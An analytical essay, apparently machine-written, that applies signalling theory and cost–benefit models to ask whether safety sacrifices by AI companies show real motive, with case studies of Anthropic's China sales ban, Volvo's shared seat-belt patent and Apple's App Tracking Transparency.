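# Private benefits of AI safety sacrifices: when an apparent cost is an investment

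## How a costly action can reveal a motive, and how a hidden return weakens it

AI companies sometimes give up money, time or customers and name safety as the reason. They hold back a finished model, turn away a class of buyers, or ask a legislature to regulate them. "Safety" here covers harm from misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons, and the possibility that very capable systems escape human control. The motive matters to outsiders because they cannot see most of what goes on inside an AI company, and a company that values safety for its own sake will probably behave better out of sight than one that values only profit and power. A company can express concern about safety while giving up almost nothing, so observers look for acts that require a sacrifice, but many of these acts also benefit the company.

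For example, in September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stopped serving any company more than half owned by businesses headquartered in China or another region it does not sell to, wherever the company itself operates. An executive put the effect on revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), citing the Financial Times. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic listed the decision among things it had done against its own short-term interest.

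This can be read as a sacrifice, in which the company turned away paying customers to keep a rival state's army and intelligence services from using its technology. But Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also warns that the barred companies could use Claude for distillation (training one's own model on the outputs of a stronger one) and then compete with American firms, so the restriction can also be read as protecting Anthropic's product from copying. A lawyer quoted in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest. Both readings fit the public facts, and choosing between them requires a theory of when a cost is evidence of a motive.

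### Spence's job market

The theory comes from labour economics. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can distinguish the more productive applicants from the rest, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

In the example, workers in Group I produce 1 unit of value for the employer and workers in Group II produce 2. Anyone can acquire education, but a level *y* costs Group I workers *y*, in money and effort, and Group II workers only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. If *y\** is 1.5, a Group I worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without it, so Group I workers don't get it. A Group II worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is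 more than 1, so Group II workers do. The employer's belief that educated workers are the productive ones is therefore correct. The same thing happens at any *y\** between 1 and 2.

A signal is informative only if it costs less for people who have the hidden quality, which Spence calls the critical assumption. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and a degree would carry no information, however expensive it was.

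Group II workers gain overall from signalling, so a return to the sender does not by itself make a signal uninformative. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on signalling and cooperation, requires that one type of sender gain overall and the other lose. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes the same point about states that try to show peaceful intentions: the signal has to be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender, but it may cost the honest one little or nothing. How much an act hurts a company is therefore a poor measure of what the act reveals. A better test is whether a company without the motive would have found the act worth doing.

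Spence also notes, in a footnote, that education may be enjoyable or bring status, and that such returns count as benefits alongside the wage. Suppose student life is worth 0.6 to everybody. With *y\** still at 1.5, a Group I worker who enrols now ends up with 2 − 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 they would get without enrolling. Both groups therefore enrol, and the employer can't use the degree to tell them apart. An employer who knew about the 0.6 could separate the groups again by raising the education requirement to a level between 1.6 and 3.2. An employer who did not know would go on trusting the uninformative degree, at least for a while.

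In Spence's hiring model, an employer's mistaken beliefs about applicants last only for a while, because the employer watches people work after hiring them and corrects those beliefs. Observers of an AI company have no such regular check, since a motive does not show up in output the way productivity does. Unlike Spence's applicants, who enter the market rarely and have no reputation to protect, an AI company also deals with the same customers and officials for years, which gives even a cynical company some reason to behave well.

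### Four kinds of cost

The form a cost takes affects how easily a company can recover it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied a scheme of four cost types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The scheme draws on *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by the political scientist Quek, which sorts costs by whether the sender pays them now or later and whether they depend on what the sender does next.

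A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that will hurt it only if it breaks its word, such as a promise to test every model before release. Such a promise is attractive because a company that means to keep it loses nothing by making it, but it binds only as tightly as the penalty for breaking it. Anthropic has amended one of its core safety principles. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Whether or not that is fair to the motive, a commitment the company can rewrite with tolerable consequences was never a very strong signal, because making it put little at risk.

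Sunk costs are paid at the outset and cannot be recovered, whatever happens next. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. Older industries have plainer examples. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on how investors measure corporate greenwashing, contrasts refitting a factory with publishing a net-zero pledge, and notes that a communications team cannot decommission a coal boiler. But a new boiler may also cut the fuel bill. In that case an investor can see that the owner spent real money, but learns little about whether the owner cares about the climate.

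A company must pay installment costs over time, whether or not anyone responds to the signal. The obvious example in AI is holding back a finished model, and CSET classified Anthropic's delay of the first Claude chatbot as an installment cost. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, explained why such delays quickly become expensive. Developers recover much of the enormous cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay uses up part of that window. Ball was objecting to delays caused by government, but a voluntary delay shortens the window in the same way.

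A reducible cost is one that a company pays now and can recover later through its own conduct. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer pays for the research now, and if it uses the resulting methods to find faults, it may recover part of the expense by avoiding repairs.

Quek tested how credible people find each kind of costly signal, with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. The participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at the low cost and 4.27 at the high cost, so only the high cost made the threat more credible. Tied hands produced a similar pattern. With installments,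 even the high cost made no statistically clear difference compared with no cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

These judgements about imaginary countries measure what people believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe. A reducible cost persuaded people more than one that was gone for good because Country X recovered its outlay only if it did what it had said it would do, so a bluffer would have lost the money. A company that builds a testing laboratory and earns the cost back by testing is in a similar position. But if the company earns the cost back through admiring press coverage on the day of the announcement, the spending is weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would have received the same coverage.

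### Cost, return and the value of safety

Let *C* be the gross cost of an act, meaning everything the company gives up before counting any return. Let *B* be the private return it expects, meaning any benefit to the company itself, including sales, influence and harm to competitors. Let *v* be the most money it would pay for the safety the act achieves. A company that cares only about profit and power acts if *B* ≥ *C*, while one that also values safety acts if *B* + *v* ≥ *C*.

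Take *C* = 200 and *v* = 150, in millions of dollars if one likes. When *B* is below 50, neither company acts, since even the one that values safety finds the price too high. When *B* is 200 or more, both act. Only in between does the act separate them, and the general form of that condition is

*C* − *v* ≤ *B* < *C*.

This is Spence's critical assumption in another form. Both companies face a cost of 200, but for the one that values safety the cost is in effect only 50, and that discount corresponds to Group II's cheaper education. An act inside the band is a net sacrifice because it costs more than the company could expect to get back. An act with *B* at or above *C*, presented to the public as a sacrifice, is a disguised investment.

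If observers knew *B*, they could calculate a minimum for *v*. For example, a company that pays 200 and expects 120 back must value something else at 80 or more. Observers usually have only a rough idea of *B*, so the act can be stronger or weaker evidence of a motive.

Suppose an observer is unsure what return the company expected, and describes that uncertainty with a normal distribution that has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 60. The observer then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the company expected a return between 90 and 210. Before the act, the observer thinks it as likely as not that the company values safety.

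*B* is normally distributed with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 60. A company that cares only about profit and power acts if *B* is at least 200, which is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that it acts is 20%. A company that values safety acts if *B* is at least 50, which is 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance that it acts is 95%.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the act if the company values safety, divided by the chance if it does not. Using the unrounded chances, it is 0.952/0.202, or about 4.7. An act is evidence of the motive if its ratio is above 1, and gives no information if the ratio is exactly 1.

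We can turn the ratio into a probability by considering a thousand companies, half of each type, all facing this choice. About 476 of the 500 that value safety go ahead, and so do about 101 of the other 500. Of the 577 that act, 476 value safety, so seeing a company act raises the observer's probability that it values safety from 50% to 82%.

Now suppose the observer learns of benefits they had missed, such as large customers preferring suppliers who do this sort of thing, and raises the mean of *B* to 220. The threshold of 200 is now a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so a company with no interest in safety acts 63% of the time, while one that values safety almost always acts. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.998/0.631, about 1.6, so the same sacrifice has lost most of its value as evidence. In the imaginary thousand, 499 companies that value safety and 315 that don't go ahead,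 so the probability that a company that acts values safety is 499/814, or 61%.

| Observer's view of *B* | Profit-only company acts | Safety-valuing company acts | Likelihood ratio | Probability it values safety, after the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 50, standard deviation 60 | 0.6% | 50% | 80 | 99% |
| Mean 150, standard deviation 60 | 20% | 95% | 4.7 | 82% |
| Mean 150, standard deviation 120 | 34% | 80% | 2.4 | 70% |
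| Mean 220, standard deviation 60 | 63% | 99.8% | 1.6 | 61% |

In the row with a mean of 50, the act nearly proves the motive, but a company with that motive performs it only half the time. Yoder sees the same obstacle between states. The most convincing gestures of goodwill often require large sacrifices from sincere states too, so these states hold back and make weaker gestures that others can copy. In the row with the wider spread, the observer expects the same average return as before but is less sure of it, and that uncertainty alone makes the act less convincing.

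Declining to act is also evidence about motive. With the mean at 220, the observer's estimated probability that a company values safety falls from 50% to below 1% if the company declines, because a company that valued safety at 150 would hardly ever pass up an action that costs so little. When the safe action is profitable, declining it is therefore strong evidence that a company doesn't value safety, even though taking it would show little about the company's motive.

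The exact percentages deserve no weight because they depend on invented inputs. The direction of the effect is more robust, and economists have found it in richer models. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) let people differ in their greed as well as their altruism, and in the full model also in how much they care about their image. An observer then has to infer from a single act how far the motives were intrinsic, material or reputational. Rewards add noise to this signal and can even reverse its meaning. Publicity can do the same, because observers may suspect that a good deed done in public was done for the sake of being seen. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts are typically fewer than 1% of donations and that people admire them most. AI companies tend to announce their sacrifices, and the announcement is often how they obtain the private return.

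Even with an exact estimate of *B*, a net sacrifice would show only that the company valued something besides its own profit and power, which need not be safety. Yoder describes this as ambiguity about which issue motivates the sender. If Anthropic did lose money by giving up its Chinese-owned customers, it might have acted out of fear of dangerous AI, attachment to American military advantage, or both, and people who care about one of these may be indifferent to the other.

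### What comes back, and when

The size of *B* depends on who sees the action. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that the same signal from an AI developer reaches workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, who may each interpret it differently. Each group can also reward it differently, and five kinds of private return recur.

Enterprise trust is business customers' willingness to buy from a supplier they think unlikely to leak their data or embarrass them. Recruitment is an advantage in hiring researchers who worry about AI. They may prefer an employer who seems to share that worry, and may accept less pay or stay longer. A company's regulatory position improves when officials come to trust its advice, or when new rules resemble what it already does. Brand is a distinct public reputation, which is valuable when rival products are hard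 to tell apart. Harm to rivals, the least comfortable of the five, can benefit a company that supports a rule or practice that costs it something but costs competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

These returns tend to grow once people notice them. Rosenstock asks how knowledge of a signal's role in an incentive scheme can undermine the link between the signal and what it is supposed to mean. In this report's terms, customers who begin to reward safety gestures raise *B* for every company, sincere or not. The gestures then become more common but reveal less about motives. The public may still be better off, since a precaution works the same whatever the motive behind it.

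Only the expected return, which a company could foresee when it decided, bears on its motive. The realised return, which it later received, can be very different. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of public statements, which found that in 2026 about five in every thousand of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times the rate at its competitor OpenAI. Critics accused the company of having helped in this way to bring on a ban, in June, on foreign access to its newest models. Even if they were right, the ban would not turn the warnings into a sacrifice. If Anthropic had issued them to win favour in Washington, they were an investment that failed. Likewise, an unforeseen windfall does not make a sincere act cynical.

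It is hard to establish what a company foresaw, but there is sometimes evidence. Hughes (2025), in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic understood it would lose some business to rivals. This is evidence that Anthropic expected a cost, but it doesn't show what the company expected to gain.

A short ledger keeps these things apart for any one act. It has four lines:

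- the gross cost;
- the private returns, by kind;
- what the company could have foreseen of both when it decided;
- what a purely profit-seeking company would have done in its place.

The last line determines whether the act is evidence of motive. It is also the hardest to fill in, because nobody observes what an otherwise identical company that sought only profit would have done. The closest substitute is a competitor that faced a similar choice, but competitors differ in their customers, finances and standing with governments, so one that chose differently may simply have faced a different *C* or *B*.

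## Volvo: the shared seat belt patent and a brand built on safety

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo began fitting a new three-point seat belt as standard, and it let other manufacturers copy the design. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* calls this a gift to the industry, made "without payment or claims". This is a useful first case because enough time has passed for the private returns to appear.

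### The belt and its patent

Nils Bohlin designed ejection seats and pilots' belts at the aircraft maker Saab until Volvo hired him away, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Some earlier car belts had both a chest strap and a hip strap, but in a crash they put much of the load on the backrest, which could bend forward, and they pressed down on the spine. Bohlin solved these problems in his American patent, *Safety belt*, by anchoring the belt to the car itself at three points, one behind the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat. A continuous strap runs from the shoulder across the chest to a buckle at the far side, then back across the hips.

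Volvo applied for a Swedish patent in August 1958 and an American one a year later, and received the American patent in July 1962. Its fairly narrow claims cover a particular arrangement of straps and anchors, and it cites earlier harnesses, including a combined shoulder and lap belt from 1951. In a 2009 press release quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Volvo described the belt as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation".

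Volvo also built on other people's work. According to the state power company Vattenfall, two of its engineers developed a diagonal chest belt because so many employees were getting hurt on the roads, and a surgeon who advised them brought the idea to Volvo's new president, Gunnar Engellau. Volvo adopted the diagonal belt first. Bohlin (1981) recalled in *Refinements of Restraint System Design* that Volvo's accident investigators then found that people could slide under the belt or be thrown out of the car. The three-point belt was the remedy for these problems.

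The patent is an ordinary one, assigned to Volvo, and doesn't mention free use, but an owner can waive royalties without changing the patent. Most of the evidence for the waiver dates from decades later. Truth or Fiction found that a popular quotation, in which Volvo supposedly decided that the belt had more value as a free life-saving tool than as a source of profit, comes from a 2013 article. In a 2009 release, Volvo said it opened the patent "immediately". Bohlin's 1981 history credits several rival belt makers by name but doesn't mention the offer. It says that until the mid-1960s almost all the three-point belts in Sweden were in Volvos, so either other carmakers were slow to take up a free design or the offer came later than is usually claimed. Volvo probably did forgo royalties, but it is much less clear when it decided to and what it expected in return.

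### What Volvo gave up

Volvo Group's account gives no figure for the lost licence income, so any estimate is rough. A lap belt cost an American carmaker about $5 in the mid-1950s. A 5% royalty at that price would have been 25 cents a belt, or $500,000 for every million cars with two front belts.

Even that may be generous, because Volvo might have struggled to collect royalties. Another Swedish firm, Bröderna Ottosson, applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1957 and obtained it in 1961. It lost the patent in 1965, when a competitor, later renamed Autoliv, showed that Saab's rally cars had used three-point belts before the application, according to Autoliv's *Why not to wear a seatbelt?* Volvo's claims were different and might have survived a similar challenge, but a carmaker that didn't want to pay could have fitted a diagonal belt or a three-point belt of another shape instead.

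The patent would have become more valuable later. Swedish rules issued in 1966 adopted much of Volvo's approach and in practice excluded the main rival type of three-point belt, and the law required three-point belts in front seats from the 1969 model year. If Volvo had kept its right to royalties, it could have profited from every new car. But a regulator would probably have hesitated to require a design that one manufacturer controlled, so without the waiver, part of this income might never have existed.

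Fitting the belts to every car may have been the larger expense. Ford calculated in the mid-1950s that five belts a car would cost it $25, or more than $37.5 million over a year's production, and decided to sell belts as an option. Volvo made front three-point belts standard in Scandinavia ten years before Swedish law required them. It could recover some of the expense through the price of the car if buyers wanted belts, but in 1959 much of the industry believed they didn't.

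### "Safety doesn't sell"

That belief owed a good deal to Ford's experience with its 1956 models. The cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way gradually in a crash, and lap belts and a padded dashboard were available at extra cost. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, pulled ahead in sales that winter. In late January Ford's management ordered less emphasis on safety, and by late summer Ford had dropped it from its advertisements entirely.

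Ronan argues that the industry drew the wrong lesson. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, and its factory sales fell slightly less than the industry's. Ford said that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Its suppliers had been making about 50 buckles a month, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

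Most of these figures come from Ford, and Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, had championed the campaign. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year while Ford had barely changed its own, so the sales figures can't isolate the effect of the advertising. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of safety drove buyers away.

McNamara had mixed motives, a pattern that will recur with AI companies. Ronan thinks McNamara sincerely believed carmakers had a duty to reduce injuries. But McNamara also needed something to advertise in a weak year for styling, and he warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did nothing.

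GM objected that safety advertising hurt all carmakers. Its executives reportedly pressed Ford to stop because talk of collisions made driving seem less romantic. Whether or not they were right, GM had more reason to worry than a small company did. If such advertising discourages people from buying cars, a firm with half the market bears about half the loss. A small importer such as Volvo would have borne very little of it and kept any customers it won from competitors.

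Airlines have long shared GM's view. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s carriers avoided showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work in advertisements, in case these made people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. A company that advertises safety therefore also risks looking worse than its competitors after an accident.

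Gioino thinks Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is making the airlines' mistake, because a company that presents itself as the careful one implies that the industry is dangerous. But Gioino also reports that the same positioning reassures corporate buyers. Safety talk can shrink the demand for AI and still raise one developer's share of it. If it does both, the commercial case for such talk should weaken as that developer grows.

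### The reputation that followed

Volvo's focus on safety paid off, whether or not the company intended it as an investment. Bohlin cites a 1978 survey in which American officials observed 84,000 motorists and found 44.6% of Volvo drivers wearing belts, against 18.5% of drivers generally. He credited the belts' comfort. Another explanation is that Volvo attracted people who already cared about safety, in which case people were buying Volvos because of their safety. In Sweden in 1979, about 9 occupants died per 100,000 Volvos in use, compared with 19 per 100,000 for all cars, though careful drivers may account for part of that gap too.

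It is harder to say how much of the reputation came from sharing the patent, since Volvo would have been known for belts anyway. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* credits the open patent with helping to establish Volvo as a leader in safety, and Priceonomics points out that sharing the design suited the brand and that hoarding it would have damaged the brand. Neither offers sales or price data. The best evidence of a return may be that Volvo still mentions the shared patent more than sixty years later in *Safety is in our DNA*, a page aimed at car buyers.

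Volvo later took a more visible commercial risk when it announced in 2019 that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h. When the limit took effect in May 2020, Volvo Cars said it was acting "even if this means losing potential customers". Bloomberg's *Volvo Cars to End Limitless Autobahn Thrills by Capping Speeds* noted that buyers who wanted to drive very fast on German motorways would have to buy from another carmaker. Unlike a seat belt, a speed limit reduces what the buyer's car can do and also protects other road users.

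The sacrifice was probably small, though. Most countries forbid driving near 180 km/h, and Volvo chose the figure to balance safety against buyers' attitudes, according to Auto Express' *Volvo limits new cars to 112mph top speed*. German competitors commonly set their limiters at about 250 km/h. Kane (2020), in *Volvo Limits Speed To 180 Km/h*, also saw a benefit for electric cars, which Volvo hoped would soon make up half its sales. Volvo sold a record 705,452 cars in 2019, so the announcement did no obvious harm, but the limit had not yet taken effect.

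### Which kinds of AI safety resemble a seat belt

A seat belt protects the person who pays for it, and a driver who buys a car without one goes without the protection. Preventing an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including people who aren't the developer's customers. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $200 million and averts expected harm worth $10 billion, spread evenly over 8 billion people, so that each person gains $1.25. If the developer has 100 million customers, their combined gain is $125 million, so charging them the full value of their protection would not cover the cost. In practice the developer could charge almost nothing for it, because the precaution would still protect customers who switched to a less careful competitor.

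Outsiders could also measure whether belts worked. In 1956 the American consumer group Consumers Union tested 39 brands and failed two-thirds of them, including belts that several carmakers offered as options. Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar crashed cars that didn't, and found about 60% less injury in the cars with belts. By 1981 Bohlin had data on roughly 50,000 accidents involving Volvos, from which he estimated that front belts cut severe and fatal injuries by about 68%. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, because nobody has observed one. Outsiders can test whether a model gives dangerous help or evades supervision, but they have to guess how much less likely a catastrophe is when a model does well on those tests.

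Some safety properties of AI systems resemble a seat belt. A model can keep a customer's data confidential, ignore hostile instructions hidden in a web page, and avoid actions it has no permission to take, such as deleting files. The customer suffers when the model fails at these things, and an outsider can estimate the failure rate by running many trials. Business customers pay for this kind of reliability, so a developer has reason to supply it whatever its motives.

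Refusing to help a stranger build a biological weapon mostly protects people who are not customers, as does guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft. Other safety work can benefit both customers and the public. For example, a method that keeps today's models within their permissions may also help to control more capable ones. A developer can earn money from such work, so doing it is weak evidence of the developer's motives.

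Volvo's decision to share its seat belt patent is a closer parallel to preventing a catastrophe than its decision to fit belts in its own cars, because sharing the patent protected other companies' customers, who paid Volvo nothing. An AI developer that publishes a safety technique for competitors to use is in a similar position, since the main benefit it can get is credit.

The ledger for the shared patent is as follows:

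- Gross cost: royalties of unknown size, plus any sales Volvo could have won as the only maker with the design. Both were limited by the alternatives open to competitors, and a court challenge might have ended them.
- Private returns: mainly brand, over several decades. Volvo's regulatory position may also have benefited, since Swedish rules came to resemble what it already did.
- What was foreseeable: some credit, because Volvo's sales handbook had called safety a fundamental principle as early as 1936. Ford's retreat gave it little reason to expect a lasting commercial advantage, but while other carmakers preferred other belts, the royalties must have looked small too.
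- What a purely profit-seeking company would have done: possibly the same, since the waiver was cheap and suited the brand, or it might have asked for a modest royalty. The waiver is therefore weak evidence of motive. Making the belts standard in 1959 is somewhat better evidence, because Ford had considered that expense and declined it.

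## Apple: privacy as a product feature and a burden on rivals

Like Volvo, Apple built a reputation on protecting its customers, but Volvo's patent waiver helped its competitors, while one of Apple's best-known privacy measures reduced other companies' revenue. Apple earns most of its revenue from devices and app sales, whereas Google and Meta depend on advertising that uses personal data, so Apple loses less revenue by protecting that data than they would. In Spence's job market, education was informative about productivity because only productive workers had a similar advantage in acquiring it. Apple's advantage comes from its business model, so it is weak evidence of what the company values.

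### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but did not know the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove both obstacles and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple had already handed over the phone's online backups, but the latest was made six weeks before the attack.

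Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, refused in an open letter, arguing that the software could be used to unlock many other phones. Complying would have taken little work. An Apple engineer told the court it would occupy six to ten people for two to four weeks. By refusing, Apple risked penalties for contempt of court, an unfavourable precedent and a hostile new law. It also risked its popularity. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

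Apple also had commercial reasons to refuse. In a New York case the previous October, its lawyers had argued that forcing it to extract data from a phone could damage customers' trust and tarnish its brand. In California, the Justice Department used this argument against Apple, telling the court that the company's refusal seemed to rest on its business model and marketing strategy. The October filing is useful evidence of what Apple expected, because it predates the attack. But Apple's lawyers had a reason to exaggerate the harm, since a court could excuse the company if the burden on it was unreasonable.

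The New York Times reported that Apple had asked the FBI to make its request under seal, and that the government chose to make it public. This suggests Apple was not looking for publicity, which a public dispute would have brought. But Apple may have wanted secrecy for other reasons, such as avoiding public anger.

In late March the government said it had opened the phone with outside help and dropped its case. Apple paid legal fees and lost some goodwill, much less than it had risked. A profit-seeking company might have taken the same risk, because one successful order would have encouraged many more, including from foreign governments, and each would have weakened privacy as a selling point of the iPhone.

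### How the tracking prompt works

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. For example, a shoe shop's app could report a purchase under that number, and Meta could match it to someone who had seen the shop's advertisement on Instagram. Until 2021, apps could read the identifier unless the user had found the setting to block this.

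In April 2021, Apple reversed the default by introducing App Tracking Transparency. An app must now ask the user's permission before combining its data with other companies' data for advertising, in a window that offers "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Without permission, the app receives zeros instead of the identifier. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of American iPhone and iPad users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

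Apple also sells advertising, mostly to developers who want their apps to appear prominently in App Store searches. It targets these ads with data from its own services and does not combine that data with other companies', so the ads fall outside its definition of tracking. Tsai (2026), *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*, quotes Apple's reply when developers in Britain sued over the rule in September 2026, that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers". This is true of the rule's wording, but that wording covers what Apple's competitors did without restricting Apple's own ad targeting.

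Apple asks permission for its own targeting in a separate window from the tracking prompt. The writer Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), noticed that Apple put the option to refuse at the top in the tracking prompt and at the bottom in the one for its own targeting.

### What the prompt did to advertising

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion that year, more than 8% of its 2021 revenue of about $118 billion. Meta had an interest in blaming Apple for a weak year in which Meta also faced new competition from TikTok, but independent evidence supports a large effect.

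*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) used experiments covering more than 70,000 advertisers to compare two ways of targeting advertisements. Meta aimed some at likely buyers, using purchase data from outside its apps, and others only at people likely to click. Without the outside data, the median cost of winning an additional customer rose from about $44 to $60, or 37%. The experiments simulated a complete loss of the data, which is more than Apple's rule caused. The research team included a Meta employee.

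*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) compares online shops that had depended heavily on Meta's advertising with those that had not, before and after the rule took effect in April 2021. The dependent shops lost more than a third of their revenue relative to the others, and smaller firms suffered most.

The change improved privacy but did not end tracking. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store from before and after the change. The newer versions contained about as many tracking components as the older ones. Most could no longer use the advertising identifier without permission, but nine apps generated a shared substitute from other characteristics of the device, a practice Apple forbids.

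Apple's own gain is harder to measure. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's search ads accounted for 58% of iPhone app downloads that followed an ad click, up from 17% a year earlier. The figures came from Branch, a company that measures such clicks, and may exaggerate the shift because the new rule also made it harder to connect a download with an ad on a competitor's service.

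Apple could also have gained from apps that gave up advertising and charged users instead. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app or for something inside it, but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, as PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) explains. However, a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which PPC Land also describes, used apps on Google's store as a comparison group and found that the rule made apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or fewer than one extra app in a thousand. Any profit Apple made from the shift must therefore have come mostly from purchases inside apps.

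### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains the economics of such measures. A company that undercuts its competitors to ruin them loses money at first and profits only if they leave the market. If it raises their costs instead, it may profit at once, even if every competitor survives. It can come out ahead even if its own costs rise too, as long as the price it can charge rises by more.

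Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of a product. A large company can make a unit for $6, while many small competitors need $8. Competition among the small firms holds the price at $8, and the large company wins every customer by charging slightly less, for a profit of about $200. It then supports a safety rule that adds $1 to its own cost per unit and $3 to theirs. The price can now rise to $11, which increases the large company's margin from about $2 to about $4. Even if a quarter of the customers stop buying, its profit rises to about $300 (75 × $4).

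The gross cost is $125, which is $75 in compliance plus the $50 that the company used to earn from the 25 customers who left. The private return is $225, an extra $3 on each of the 75 units it still sells. The company can truthfully say that it backed a rule that raised its costs and lost it a quarter of its customers, but it is $100 better off. If the rule had added $1 to everyone's costs, the price would have risen to $9, the margin would have stayed at $2, and every lost customer would have reduced the company's profit.

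The tracking rule raised rivals' costs by making their advertisements less effective. An advertiser who must pay Meta $60 for a customer instead of $44 has a reason to look elsewhere, and an app developer could turn to Apple. But most of Meta's advertisers, such as shoe shops, had little use for advertisements in the App Store, so Apple could capture only a small part of what Meta lost. The rule also angered developers and may have reduced Apple's commissions from games that relied on targeted advertising to find paying players.

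### The rulings in France, Italy and Germany

Competition authorities in all three countries accepted that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law requires, but they objected to how it had done so.

The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains that permission given in Apple's window did not satisfy French data protection law, so publishers had to ask again in their own window. Users therefore had to agree twice to be tracked, though one refusal was enough to prevent it. For its own advertising, Apple asked for no consent until late 2021, and afterwards it asked only once. Small publishers suffered most because they had little data of their own.

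In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) added a fine of €98.6 million, also over the double request. The two fines together equal roughly six hours of Apple's 2025 revenue. Commissions from the App Store and revenue from Apple's advertising division both rose after 2021, according to the authority's *Executive Summary*. These increases do not show that the rule caused them, but they count against the idea that Apple suffered from it.

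Germany's Bundeskartellamt objected to the double request and to the design of the windows. In its preliminary view, the tracking window used a warning hand and the word "tracking" to steer people towards refusal, while Apple's own window steered them towards consent. The regulator closed the case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding of infringement, after Apple agreed to redesign both windows and let publishers combine the two requests. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them.

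Apple has contested most of this. It took the French decision to the Paris Court of Appeal (Comte and Hirst, 2025, *Apple appeals French watchdog's app tracking transparency decision*) and said it would appeal the Italian one. In October 2025 it warned that lobbying might force it to withdraw the feature from the European Union. In Germany it defended the existing window as clear and effective and said German data protection authorities agreed, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*.

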